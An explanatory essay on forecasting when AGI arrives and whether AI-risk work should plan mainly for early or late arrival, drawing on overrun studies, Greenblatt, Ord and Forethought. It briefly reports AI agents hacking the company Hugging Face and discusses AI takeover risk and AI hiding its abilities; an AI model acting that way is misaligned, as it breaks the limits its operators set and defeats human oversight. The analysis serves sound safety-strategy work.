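Research on other warnings suggests that false alarms matter. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had people use a forecast to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Many false alarms made them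 trust the advice less, but they made better decisions when the forecast included a probability.

Tornado warnings are frequent and local, and people can see afterwards whether one came true. AGI warnings are rarer and their deadlines vaguer, so the effect may not be the same size for them. The second experiment offers a partial remedy, which is to state a probability along with the date. That only works if people take the probability into account, and some critics of *AI 2027* think most people treat a 10% chance of disaster as either impossible or certain.

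A disappointing product can also make people overreact in the other direction. Interest in the normal-technology thesis surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published the next month, called this strange. If one release can change someone's view of where AI is going, that view probably had little evidence behind it.

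### How late do projects run?

Good evidence supports the general claim that large projects run late. But to correct a forecast, a forecaster needs to know how many projects finish on time and how late the worst ones are, as well as the average overrun.

In the thesis study by Buehler and colleagues, 37 students predicted when they would finish, giving both a best guess and a date that assumed everything went as badly as it possibly could. The worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, about a week too short. About 30% of the students finished by their best guess, and fewer than half finished by their worst-case date.

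Most of the best-known evidence on large projects is about cost. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared budgets with final costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. Final costs averaged 28% over budget, and nearly nine in ten projects went over. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

*Should We Build More Large Dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) measured cost and time for 245 dams. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) studied 1,471 IT projects.

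| Projects | Measure | Average overrun | Share on target or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student theses | Time | 64% | about 30% |
| Large dams | Time | 44% (median 27%) | about 20% |
| Large dams | Cost | 96% (median 27%) | about 25% |
| Transport projects | Cost | 28% | about 14% |
| IT projects | Cost | 27% | not given here |

Cost overruns are a poor guide to delays. A company can spend twice its budget and still finish on time, and AI developers have been raising far more money than anyone planned a few years ago. For the dams, the average cost overrun was more than double the average delay. Someone who reads that a class of projects runs 96% over and doubles the forecast time to AGI has probably mistaken a cost overrun for a delay.

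### What shape of correction fits

A fixed delay fits the evidence badly, because the overrun grew with the length of the task. Buehler and colleagues also asked students about shorter tasks, including ordinary school assignments. The students expected the assignments to take about 6 days, but they took about 11. That is an overrun of 5 days, compared with nearly 22 for the theses.

That suggests multiplying the forecast by a range of factors rather than a single one, because some projects do finish on time. We can work out the effect on early arrival for the forecaster from the previous section, who began with a median of 5 years, a log standard deviation of 0.8 and a 26% chance of AGI within three years. If overruns also follow a lognormal curve, with 30% of projects on time and an average duration 1.64 times the estimate, as with the theses, the median project takes about 1.37 times as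 long as expected and the log standard deviation of the overruns is 0.6.

To combine the two curves, multiply the medians and add the squares of the log standard deviations:

median = 5 × 1.37 ≈ 6.9 years

log standard deviation = √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0

P(T ≤ 3) = Φ( ln(3 ÷ 6.85) ÷ 1.0 ) = Φ(−0.83) ≈ 20%.

If every project overran by the same factor of 1.37, the chance of AGI within three years would be 15%. Allowing for projects that finish on time raises it to 20%. Even this probably overcorrects, because the students gave single dates, while the forecaster's distribution already includes some late arrivals.

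The IT projects show a different pattern. Their average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. Those projects alone add about 33 percentage points to the overall average, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. A manager who added 27% to every budget would have added too much for most projects and far too little for the ones that overran badly.

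*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in 5,392 projects. Most overruns were small, but a few were enormous. They followed a power law, in which extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. The paper suggests that the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a fault in one spreads to the rest. Delays were less extreme than cost overruns. In the 2011 study, the worst sixth of projects ran almost 70% over schedule.

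This pattern resembles the correction that adds a slow scenario to an otherwise unchanged forecast, which left an 18% chance of AGI within three years in the earlier example. The overrun studies support a later median, but the corrections that fit them best leave the chance of early arrival at roughly a fifth. None of the studies supports the fixed delay, which would lower that chance to zero.

The studies may understate the risk of very long delays. A database of completed projects leaves out abandoned ones, and a project with no known method may never finish. This is a reason to put more probability on very late dates. Doing so has relatively little effect on the 26% chance of arrival in the next three years, because each extra 10% of weight on a slow scenario lowers it by only 2.6 points.

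### Steps and trends

In the written dialogue *AI Timelines* (2023), Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil argued about what form the correction should take. Cotra, who was then forecasting AI for a research funder, thought Kokotajlo's timetable left "little room for Hofstadter's law". Kokotajlo replied that the other two seemed to apply the law as a multiple, over decades, while he thought of it as adding about three years. He was told that adding a fixed number of years is a bad method, for AGI or anything else, without some special reason.

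Kokotajlo thinks Hofstadter's law describes the planning fallacy, which affects forecasts made by imagining a series of steps. Nobody halves the slope of solar power's decades of steady growth to allow for the law. To him, scenarios in which AGI comes soon look like lists of steps, while those in which it comes late look more like extended trends, so he doubled the wait only in the early ones. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, two years away, and doubling that wait gave him a median of 2027. He was open to adding a few more years, but found it very implausible that the correction should add fifteen.

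He also admitted making the mistake himself. He had assumed that at least one company would commit fully to the fastest route to AGI. When none did, he concluded that he had fallen for the planning fallacy, and that the tedious work of making systems useful could delay progress as much as a lack of computing power.

His distinction between steps and trends has some support in the project data. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Gardner report an average cost overrun of about 1% for solar power, against 73% for IT projects. They attribute the difference to modularity, because a solar farm repeats one small, well-understood unit thousands of times. AI development includes both repetitive and novel work. Building another data centre is closer to repetition, though it still needs power lines and permits. A forecaster has more reason to apply a large correction to work that is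 closer to novel research, such as finding a way for AI to learn on the job.

### Unknown unknowns can bring AGI forward

Erdil's doubts in the dialogue went beyond late steps. He thought it quite plausible that everyone was missing something important, even if any particular thing they could name was unlikely to be it. For example, he had once accepted an estimate of the computation used by evolution as a safe upper limit on what AGI would need. He later realised that the estimate ignored a selection effect, because only planets where evolution produced intelligence have anyone on them to make the estimate. The correction turned out not to matter, but after missing it he saw no reason to trust himself not to miss something that did.

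The main reply came from a commenter on the dialogue, who argued that the planning fallacy is a known bias in one direction and calls for later dates. Unknown unknowns, the commenter said, can be shortcuts as well as obstacles, so taking them seriously means putting more probability on both early and late dates. The commenter considered it a huge mistake to add probability only to late dates. Another reader, who had worked in civil engineering, answered that surprises in building projects are nearly always obstacles. The commenter replied that this is the planning fallacy again, because people planning a project have already imagined it going well, so most of the surprises left are bad ones.

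The worked example shows how much the distinction matters. If the forecaster keeps the five-year median and raises the log standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.2, the chance that AGI takes more than twenty years rises from 4% to 12%. The chance that it arrives within three years also rises, from 26% to

Φ( ln(3 ÷ 5) ÷ 1.2 ) = Φ(−0.43) ≈ 34%.

Cotra disagreed in the dialogue, at least for short periods. She argued that when the question is whether something will take four years or more than four, doubt on almost any point favours "more", because four years leaves little room for a shorter estimate. She was less sure that this held for twenty years, since there are many more examples of large changes to society over twenty years than over four.

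Both sides can be right because they start from different forecasts. Widening a distribution around its median moves the chance of arrival by any date towards 50%. More uncertainty therefore lowers the estimate of someone who thinks AGI within four years is 80% likely, and raises the estimate of someone who thinks it is 10% likely. Cotra's point about past examples is a separate and stronger argument for late dates, because it is based on how long large changes have taken and not on ignorance alone.

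### Have AGI forecasts erred in one direction?

A forecaster who only moves dates later needs evidence that forecasts of this kind have been too early. Todd scored recent forecasts and found that those from people outside the companies had, if anything, been too late.

The three participants in the dialogue wrote down what they expected, so their forecasts can be checked. In Erdil's median scenario, AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, after less than two. Cotra later reported in the comments on *AI Timelines* that AI's performance on software tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. But she had again overestimated how much use people other than programmers would get from AI. She had expected to be using an AI assistant to book flights and restaurants before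 AI could do coding tasks that take an hour.

Kokotajlo also found errors in both directions. Performance on the benchmarks he cared about had beaten his expectations for 2024, but companies had released large new models more slowly than he expected. In the dialogue, he had also sketched a scenario somewhat faster than his median forecast, and several of its stages happened a few months late.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also looked for something to bet on. Kokotajlo has ideas for machine learning experiments but does not write code, and he thought AI would probably be able to do the work of the engineers he needed within four years. He understood Erdil to think this would probably not happen within fifteen. AI has since succeeded at months-long software projects that are easy to check, which makes Kokotajlo's position look much stronger.

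Some specific doubts have also turned out to be wrong. One commenter argued in 2023 that AI was highly unlikely to manage a week-long software project within four years, because it lacked long-term memory and could not explore a problem by trial and error. The commenter expected the available workarounds to fail on a job of that size, but they worked.

Forecasts have often dated AI's abilities on well-defined tasks too late, and have dated its use by ordinary people too early. One would expect this pattern from Narayanan and Kapoor's account. It is a reason to move forecasts of economic effects later, but not forecasts of AGI itself. To move the AGI date later, a forecaster needs evidence about cognitive work that no benchmark measures well, such as the open-ended research at which Kapoor and colleagues found AI still failing.

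## The case for planning mainly for early arrival

Ryan Greenblatt argues that most people working on AI risk should plan for early arrival, even though Greenblatt considers it less likely than not. In a March 2026 reply to Ord's Forethought essay, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Both think a forecast should span a wide range of dates, but Ord would spread effort across early and late arrival. Greenblatt would put most of it into early arrival, because effort achieves more in that case and much of the work would still be useful if AGI came late.

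In his forecast for Redwood Research the next month, described earlier, Greenblatt warned that another week of thought had already changed the numbers moderately.

Others had much shorter forecasts. Anthropic predicted AGI by early 2027, but in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt disputed this and expected the prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of that year. Someone can reject the earliest dates and still plan mainly for early arrival, much as people buy insurance against events they don't expect.

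Taking other experts' views into account did not weaken the case much. It made Greenblatt's distribution somewhat wider and its median later, but it also raised the chance of very early arrival. To see how both can happen, suppose three forecasters give AGI a 2%, 12% and 1% chance of arriving within one year, and a 50%, 80% and 14% chance within five. The averages are 5% and 48%. If the first forecaster adopts these averages, their median moves past five years, but their chance of AGI within one year more than doubles.

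Greenblatt usually publishes numbers closer to the unadjusted ones to avoid "deference cascades", in which forecasters copy each other and then count the copies as independent opinions.

### How much leverage the argument needs

Leverage is how much good an effort does if AGI arrives at a particular time, regardless of how likely that time is. Comparing two plans means weighting each plan's leverage in each case by the probability of that case. If the chance of early arrival is 25%, a plan that helps only in that case must do more than three times as much good as a plan that helps only in the other 75% to be the better choice.

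Most plans help a little in both cases. Let p be the chance of early arrival and L the ratio between the good the early plan does if AGI comes early and the good the late plan does if it comes late. Suppose the early plan is a fraction a as useful as the late plan when AGI comes late, and the late plan is a fraction b as useful as the early plan when it comes early. The early plan is better if

L > ( (1 − p) ÷ p ) × ( (1 − a) ÷ (1 − b) ).

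The table applies this to the forecaster from the earlier example, who started with a five-year median and could lengthen it to eight years in several ways. The last column assumes that work aimed at early arrival keeps 60% of its usefulness in this sense and work aimed at late arrival keeps 20%.

| Forecast | Chance within 3 years | L needed, no transfer | L needed, with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
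| Original, median 5 years | 26% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Slow scenario added, median 8 years | 18% | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Every duration multiplied by 1.6, median 8 years | 11% | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Every date delayed by 3 years, median 8 years | 0% | no L is enough | no L is enough |

All three corrected forecasts have the same median, but they set very different bars for early planning.

Transfer also helps the argument only if one kind of work carries over better than the other. If both carry over equally well, a equals b, the second bracket becomes 1, and the early plan needs as much leverage as it did without any transfer.

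### Why effort might achieve more if AGI comes early

Greenblatt's best-known reason is that few people are working on these problems now, so each additional person makes more difference. The neglect may be worse than the size of the field suggests. A commenter on Ord's Forethought essay had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) if AGI came soon.

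Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note by Mia and Will (January 2026), examines whether people can have more impact by focusing on short timelines. It compares three dates for full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. Mia and Will agree that governments and philanthropists will probably spend more on the problem if automation takes longer to arrive, but an individual's or a movement's own resources can grow too. They estimate that effective altruism, a movement that supplies much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Over eight years, that rate would make it two to six times as large. Whether waiting raises or lowers leverage depends partly on whether your own resources grow faster than everyone else's.

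Early arrival is also easier to plan for because the world would still look like today's. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, one of the current leading American companies will very likely have done it, and safety researchers already work at those companies or know people who do. By 2045, in Forethought's scenarios, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. A government may be running the leading project, and outsiders would find it harder to reach the people in charge.

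Greenblatt also expects planning for early arrival to reduce bias, because people planning for something close tend to think in "near mode", concretely and practically. Greenblatt gives no evidence for the size of this effect, and a short deadline can make people panic.

The remaining reason is that early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. Greenblatt says the strength of this reason depends on one's views about risk and about which kinds of work have the most leverage. A simple model shows why the level of risk matters. Suppose an effort reduces the odds of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, by a small fixed percentage. The fall in the probability of takeover is then roughly proportional to r × (1 − r), where r is the risk beforehand. That product is 0.09 when the risk is 10%, 0.25 when it is 50% and about 0.05 when it is 95%, so the effort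 helps most when the outcome is uncertain. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain if AGI comes early therefore has less reason to prepare for that case than someone who puts the risk at 50%.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is pessimistic in roughly this way. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he reports having seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027. The commenter on Ord's essay similarly argues that the sooner AGI comes, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time. Both conclude that people should try to delay it. Early arrival can therefore be someone's main planning concern even if they have little hope of making it safe, provided they can help delay it.

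The danger also depends on how quickly the world changes after AGI. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about extinction expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the physical world. If they are right, there will be plenty of time to react even if AGI arrives early.

Researchers at Forethought expect early arrival and rapid change to go together. AI can improve its own software faster than it can improve chip designs or build more chip factories, and it will probably automate the software work first. The same obstacles that would delay AGI, such as each improvement being harder to find than the last, would also slow progress afterwards. The researchers see one safety advantage in early arrival, which is that today's systems gain a good understanding of human values from human writing, while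 a later kind of AI might learn in some other way and be harder to align. On balance, they expect the risk of takeover to be lower if AGI takes longer.

### What avoiding a takeover is worth

Mia and Will's main objection concerns a part of the calculation that the usual argument leaves out. Preventing a takeover does more good if the future that follows is a good one. They separate two kinds of work:

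- Takeover impact is the reduction in the chance of takeover, multiplied by the value of a future without one.
- Trajectory impact is the improvement in a future without takeover, multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Preventing a coup carried out with AI is an example.

The estimate of the value of a future without takeover assumes that nearly all of that value depends on reaching something close to the best possible future. It then multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it. Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources.

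| Chance of | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Those values surviving reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

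Mia and Will disagree by a factor of four or five about how good the future will be, but leverage depends on the ratio between each person's estimates for the two dates. Mia's estimates imply that a future without takeover is worth 0.27 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.29 times as much if AI automates its own research in 2035 rather than 2027. Will's ratio is 1.54.

Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point if full automation came in 2035. The researcher would have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could lower the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Mia's numbers, or 1.54 on Will's. A two-point reduction in 2027 would give 55% more leverage than the 2035 case on Mia's numbers and 30% more on Will's, rather than twice as much.

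The choice of plan also depends on how likely each date is. If the researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the thresholds double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points. The forecaster in the earlier table who gives early arrival a 26% chance and allows for transfer had a required ratio of 1.4. If late arrival resembles the 2035 scenario, the required ratio in risk removed rises to between 1.8 and 2.2. This adjustment makes the condition in Greenblatt's argument harder to meet, but by much less than lengthening the forecast does.

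Both authors value the middle date most. By 2035, institutions would have had more time to prepare, and slower progress would make it harder for one company or government to gain a lead that nobody else could resist. They think China would be much more likely to lead by 2045. Mia puts the chance of a decisive Chinese advantage at 10% in the earliest scenario, 30% in the middle one and 50% in the latest. Both authors put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China leads, well above their estimates if the United States leads.

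A future without takeover is worth 1.93 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2045 scenario on Mia's published numbers, and 1.58 times as much on Will's. Mia's ratio seems to contain an error, because the four probabilities published for 2045 multiply to 0.16 but the note uses 0.14. The corrected ratio is about 1.75. A reader who is less worried about China would find the latest date more attractive.

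The comparison between 2027 and 2035 depends heavily on the two vaguest rows of the table, which give the chances of empowering good values and of those values surviving. If these chances were the same at both dates, the ratios would fall from 1.29 and 1.54 to about 1.04 and 1.06. Mia calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about the last one.

The note names extreme power concentration as the main risk lowering the value of the future in the 2027 scenario, yet the row for that risk accounts for only a small part of the gap. Some of the effect may be counted in the row on values, because both authors also worried there about power held by groups slightly larger than 20.

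Mia and Will warn against relying on the results. They first thought that longer timelines would probably lead to better futures. After doing the exercise, they thought they could easily have given the shortest timeline the highest value if they had used a slightly different model or done the exercise on another day. They care more about the general lesson that the calculation should include the value of the future.

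Their ratios are therefore weak evidence against early planning, but better evidence that a higher risk of takeover does not by itself show where leverage is greatest.

### Researchers, funders and long-term work

According to Forethought's note, work on preventing takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation comes 2 to 10 years after it was written. The note's advice varies with what each person has to offer.

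Researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start immediately should probably focus on shorter timelines. If time is short, the field will lack skilled people like them more than it lacks money. The authors find it plausible that such a person can remove enough extra risk in the 2027 case to make up for the lower value of the future in that case.

Funders should aim closer to 2035. New organisations take time to hire and train people, so it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. A slower transition might also include a period when AI can do the work of human researchers and people can still control it. Funders could then pay for a great deal of safety research without hiring or training anyone.

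For work on improving the future if there is no takeover, the paper tentatively recommends planning for dates more than ten years away, such as 2045. This work matters only if there is no takeover, and takeover is more likely if AGI comes early. Suppose the chance of takeover is 40% if AGI comes early and 20% if it comes late. An improvement to the future will then matter in 60% of early cases and 80% of late ones, which makes it a third more valuable in the late case. The paper leaves open whether people could achieve larger improvements with more time. They would have better ideas and more money by then, but probably less influence over the projects building AI.

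Greenblatt thinks this counterargument deserves the most sympathy. It would succeed if a large share of all work should go to improving the future and such work has more leverage on longer timelines. Greenblatt doubts both points but is very uncertain about them, while Forethought's authors lean towards accepting the second.

Greenblatt and the note give experienced alignment researchers nearly the same advice. They differ in their advice to "most people", because the note would have many funders and people concerned with the longer-term future focus on later dates.

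### Does early work carry over?

Greenblatt expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful, and generally to do little harm, if AGI comes late. Greenblatt thinks work aimed at late arrival tends in practice to carry over less well to early arrival. With the fractions assumed above, this difference halves the leverage that early planning needs. Greenblatt presents the difference as a judgement and gives no examples.

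Some safety work would be useful whether AGI arrives early or late. A method for checking whether an AI system is hiding its abilities would be useful in 2027 and probably still useful, in some form, in 2035. Forethought points out that research aimed at short timelines also trains a community of researchers who can move on to other problems. But a programme that introduces high-school students to AI safety can hardly help by the end of 2027, and neither can supporting a junior politician who might hold an important office ten years later.

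The drawback is that if everyone works on early arrival, nobody recruits those students or builds a network of safety researchers in China, and money spent in 2035 can't make up for the lost years. Work on early arrival can still be useful if AGI comes later, but it doesn't get these jobs done. How much that matters depends on how many people follow the advice. One researcher who switches to early arrival barely changes what the field has ready for 2035, but if the whole field switched, very little of the slow work might be done by then.

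*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans that are unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months, and that they should probably drop them. Jurkovic would have them push instead for a pause, or at least a sharp slowdown, by persuading AI companies directly or by lobbying the California government. Jurkovic would add federal lobbying after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

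Jurkovic recommends that technical people measure how far AI has automated AI research and how companies divide their computing power, and that they investigate signs of misaligned behaviour. The measurements should still be useful if AGI arrives later, because regulators and researchers would want them whenever it arrives.

A political campaign is riskier. A good law could protect people for decades, but a campaign built on a warning about 2027 may struggle to get people to listen in 2029 if nothing has happened. Greenblatt says people working on short timelines should keep thinking about the downsides if AGI takes longer. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

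Recent evidence has made the case for early planning less dependent on leverage. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's finding that AI capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast as the year before, and that AI probably accounts for most of the continuing speed-up. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

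*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They would plan for early arrival even if effort achieved no more in that scenario than in others. Mowshowitz still puts the chance somewhat below 50%, so Greenblatt's original argument remains relevant to anyone with a similar view.

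### Early arrival as a reason to race

A reader of Greenblatt's reply doubted that planning for early arrival does so little harm. The reader said that Anthropic and other companies seem to reason that, because AGI could come soon, they should get to the frontier and try to make AGI safe, and that they then push the frontier forward. In this way, a belief in short timelines can help bring AGI sooner.

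Another reader answered that Greenblatt's advice was not addressed to employees of AGI companies. The reader argued that these companies exist to build AGI and would do so even without a respectable-sounding reason. The first reader replied that employees still choose to work there, and that other people fund and support the companies in the name of reducing risk.

The answer protects Greenblatt's advice to an independent researcher, who can prepare for early arrival without making it more likely. It works less well for an investor, or for a researcher deciding whether to join a leading company. Those people need to count their effect on the date itself. Take the invented risks used above, 40% for early arrival and 20% for late, with a 25% chance of early arrival. The total risk of takeover is

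0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%.

If a new competitor raises the chance of early arrival to 30%, the total risk rises to 26%. The competitor's safety work would have to remove more than one percentage point of risk to leave the world better off. It might do so, but someone who counts only the safety work will miss the risk added by the higher chance of early arrival.

The case for racing also requires believing both that AGI is near and that somebody worse will build it otherwise. Amodei made that second argument in a November 2026 essay, where he called for slower progress but rejected a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely.

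Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries will probably need an agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

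Belief in early arrival has also recently made people inside the companies more cautious. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement that Wiblin lists among the sources for the July podcast. It calls for an international effort to develop technical and political means of managing the speed of AI development. In early December, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) carried a report that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement.

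## The case for spreading effort across early and late arrival

Ord accepts most of Greenblatt's reasons for working on early arrival, but he does not think they justify advising most people to do it. In his Forethought essay of March 2026, he argues that plans should allow for a wide range of dates, because nobody knows when transformative AI will come. He says people working on AI risk should consider their combined efforts as a portfolio and check whether it includes enough work for both early and late arrival.

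### Why disagreement calls for a wide forecast

Well-informed people have disagreed for years about when AGI will arrive, even though new evidence has led nearly all of them to move their forecasts earlier. Over five years, the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5. Ord cites an essay by Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, which observes that a forecast of 10 to 20 years counted as short before ChatGPT and now counts as long.

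Anyone who predicts that AGI will arrive within a narrow range of years has to believe that most of these experts are wrong. Ord thinks this is hard to justify, because when two equally good experts disagree, each should expect the other to have the better view half the time. The experts also know different things, and no single forecaster can check all of them. For example, economists have studied earlier waves of automation, and machine learning researchers know the AI systems.

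Careful forecasters also give wide ranges. Ord points to a 2023 Epoch AI summary in which every estimate had at least 50 years between its 10% and 90% dates. Even Kokotajlo's range was nine months to 14 years when Ord discussed it with Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview released in August.

Wiblin was nervous about relying on those ranges. The AI Futures Project has modelled fast progress much more thoroughly than slow progress, so its late dates may mean little more than "it could take longer and we don't know". They might also reflect the chance that a war between the United States and China destroys civilisation, which would require quite different plans. Ord doubted that war accounted for much of the late probability, but he had no real answer to the first worry.

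Ord and Wiblin also differed over what to forecast. Many forecasters estimate when companies could build AGI if nobody stopped them. Wiblin cares more about that date because it is the deadline for deciding whether to go ahead, so someone negotiating a ban needs to know it. Ord wants to know when AGI will exist, allowing for the chance that governments ban it, because researchers whose work would continue under a ban have until then to find better methods of alignment.

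### Should every expert count equally?

The other expert has the better view half the time only if both are equally good forecasters, and forecasters have not been equally good on AI. In 2022, a forecasting tournament collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. On the four about AI benchmarks and competitions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while subject experts gave them 24.6%.

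Someone who starts by trusting both groups equally could then reweight them by the probability each gave to what happened. The experts gave 8.6% to AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the superforecasters gave 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. That result alone would give the experts 79% of the weight. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would give them 98%, but this treats the questions as independent when faster progress in language models contributed to all four outcomes. The right weight is probably between 79% and 98%.

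The tournament also asked whether AGI would exist by 2030, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom as judge. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. The average is 5% with equal weights, 7.3% with a 79% weight on the experts, and 8.9% with a 98% weight. These forecasts are four years old and look low now, but with newer ones, too, giving more weight to forecasters with better records moves the average towards their views. Those forecasters still give late dates some probability.

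There are also reasons not to change the weights too much. Across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relation to people's views on long-term risk. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a survey was about right on two AI benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, Cybench.

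When company leaders say something will happen in six months, Todd's rule is to expect it in 6 to 18 months, or one to three times as long. This rule would have worked well over the past 18 months. It corrects for schedule optimism, but it applies to the most optimistic group, and nobody has tested it on AGI itself.

So equal weights are hard to defend, at least for the next few years of AI progress. But Ord's advice doesn't depend on them. It holds as long as giving the better forecasters more weight still leaves a substantial chance of late arrival.

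### Choosing a date, or waiting for one

Ord worries that a government minister who hears "we don't know" will take it as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient. In the interview, he expanded his volcano example to show why that would be a mistake. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. A year is too short to build barriers against the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. It should also start building the barriers, so that it doesn't waste the extra time if the eruption comes late.

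Waiting for the experts to agree is no better. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is almost here, when governments will have time for only the crudest responses.

Ord argues that governments, universities and civil society do too little about early arrival and should give it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He says specialists in AI risk already do this, but he suspects that some have gone further and are simply betting on early arrival, which may lead them to neglect work that takes five years or more.

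The criticism of specialists is the weaker half of the case. Ord admits that it is hard to know what the whole field is working on, and the commenter who found almost no short-timeline research on problems other than alignment thinks that specialists hedge too little. Ord said in the interview that governments are making the bigger mistake.

### How the world would differ if AGI came late

If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the same American president and much the same leading companies and technologies as today. He would bet on something like the *AI 2027* story, in which a company recklessly starts recursive self-improvement.

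Few of these assumptions are safe for 2035. The United States will have held two more presidential elections. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is about nine years old, and in another nine years something with different properties might have replaced it. An investment bubble could have burst and put today's leading companies out of business. China might have pulled ahead in chips, perhaps because export controls pushed it to build its own industry, or might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest chip supplier. Ord also thinks governments will be more likely to run the leading projects, because voters and security officials will not want companies to build something more powerful than humanity.

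A shift in public attitudes could change the policy options most. Today, people working on AI policy usually look for as much safety as they can get without slowing progress much. If unemployment passes 10% and people are striking against AI, politicians may want to slow progress for its own sake. A treaty against superintelligence, which looks out of reach to many people today, could become popular.

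A project that is pointless if AGI arrives early can therefore be essential if it arrives late. Ord's example is a European alternative to American AI. Nobody could build one in two years, but it might be the most important thing to work on if AGI is ten years away.

Early and late arrival can call for opposite behaviour. The goodwill of today's officials and company leaders is very valuable if AGI comes in 2028. But an organisation that gave up its principles to win that goodwill may find that those people are no longer in charge if AGI comes in 2035. Ord advises anyone planning for late arrival to compromise less, avoid statements that will discredit them if nothing happens soon, and spend less time on daily AI news.

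The drawback is that nobody knows what work will be needed in 2035. In a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risks, Ord called this problem "nearsightedness". Researchers studying a distant threat may address the wrong problem, or struggle with something that later tools make easy. A survey of experts at the time put human-level AI around 2040, and Ord thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Money, political influence and committed supporters keep more of their value, because people can redirect them once the problem is clearer.

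This favours preparing for late arrival by building up general resources, except for work that has to happen in stages. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads a project to find kinds of AI with stronger guarantees of safety. If the first approach fails, the team will need time to try a second. Ord imagines governments at last becoming willing to delay superintelligence. They would agree to a delay more easily if they knew a safer route to the same benefits was already under development. A sudden increase in funding at that point could not make up for a late start.

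### Projects that take five years

Ord once hesitated to write another book because he thought AGI might arrive before the book had any effect. He now thinks he gave this worry too much weight. From the first plan to a real influence on readers, a book takes about five years. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have:

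(1 − 0.2) × value if in time = 0.8 × value if in time.

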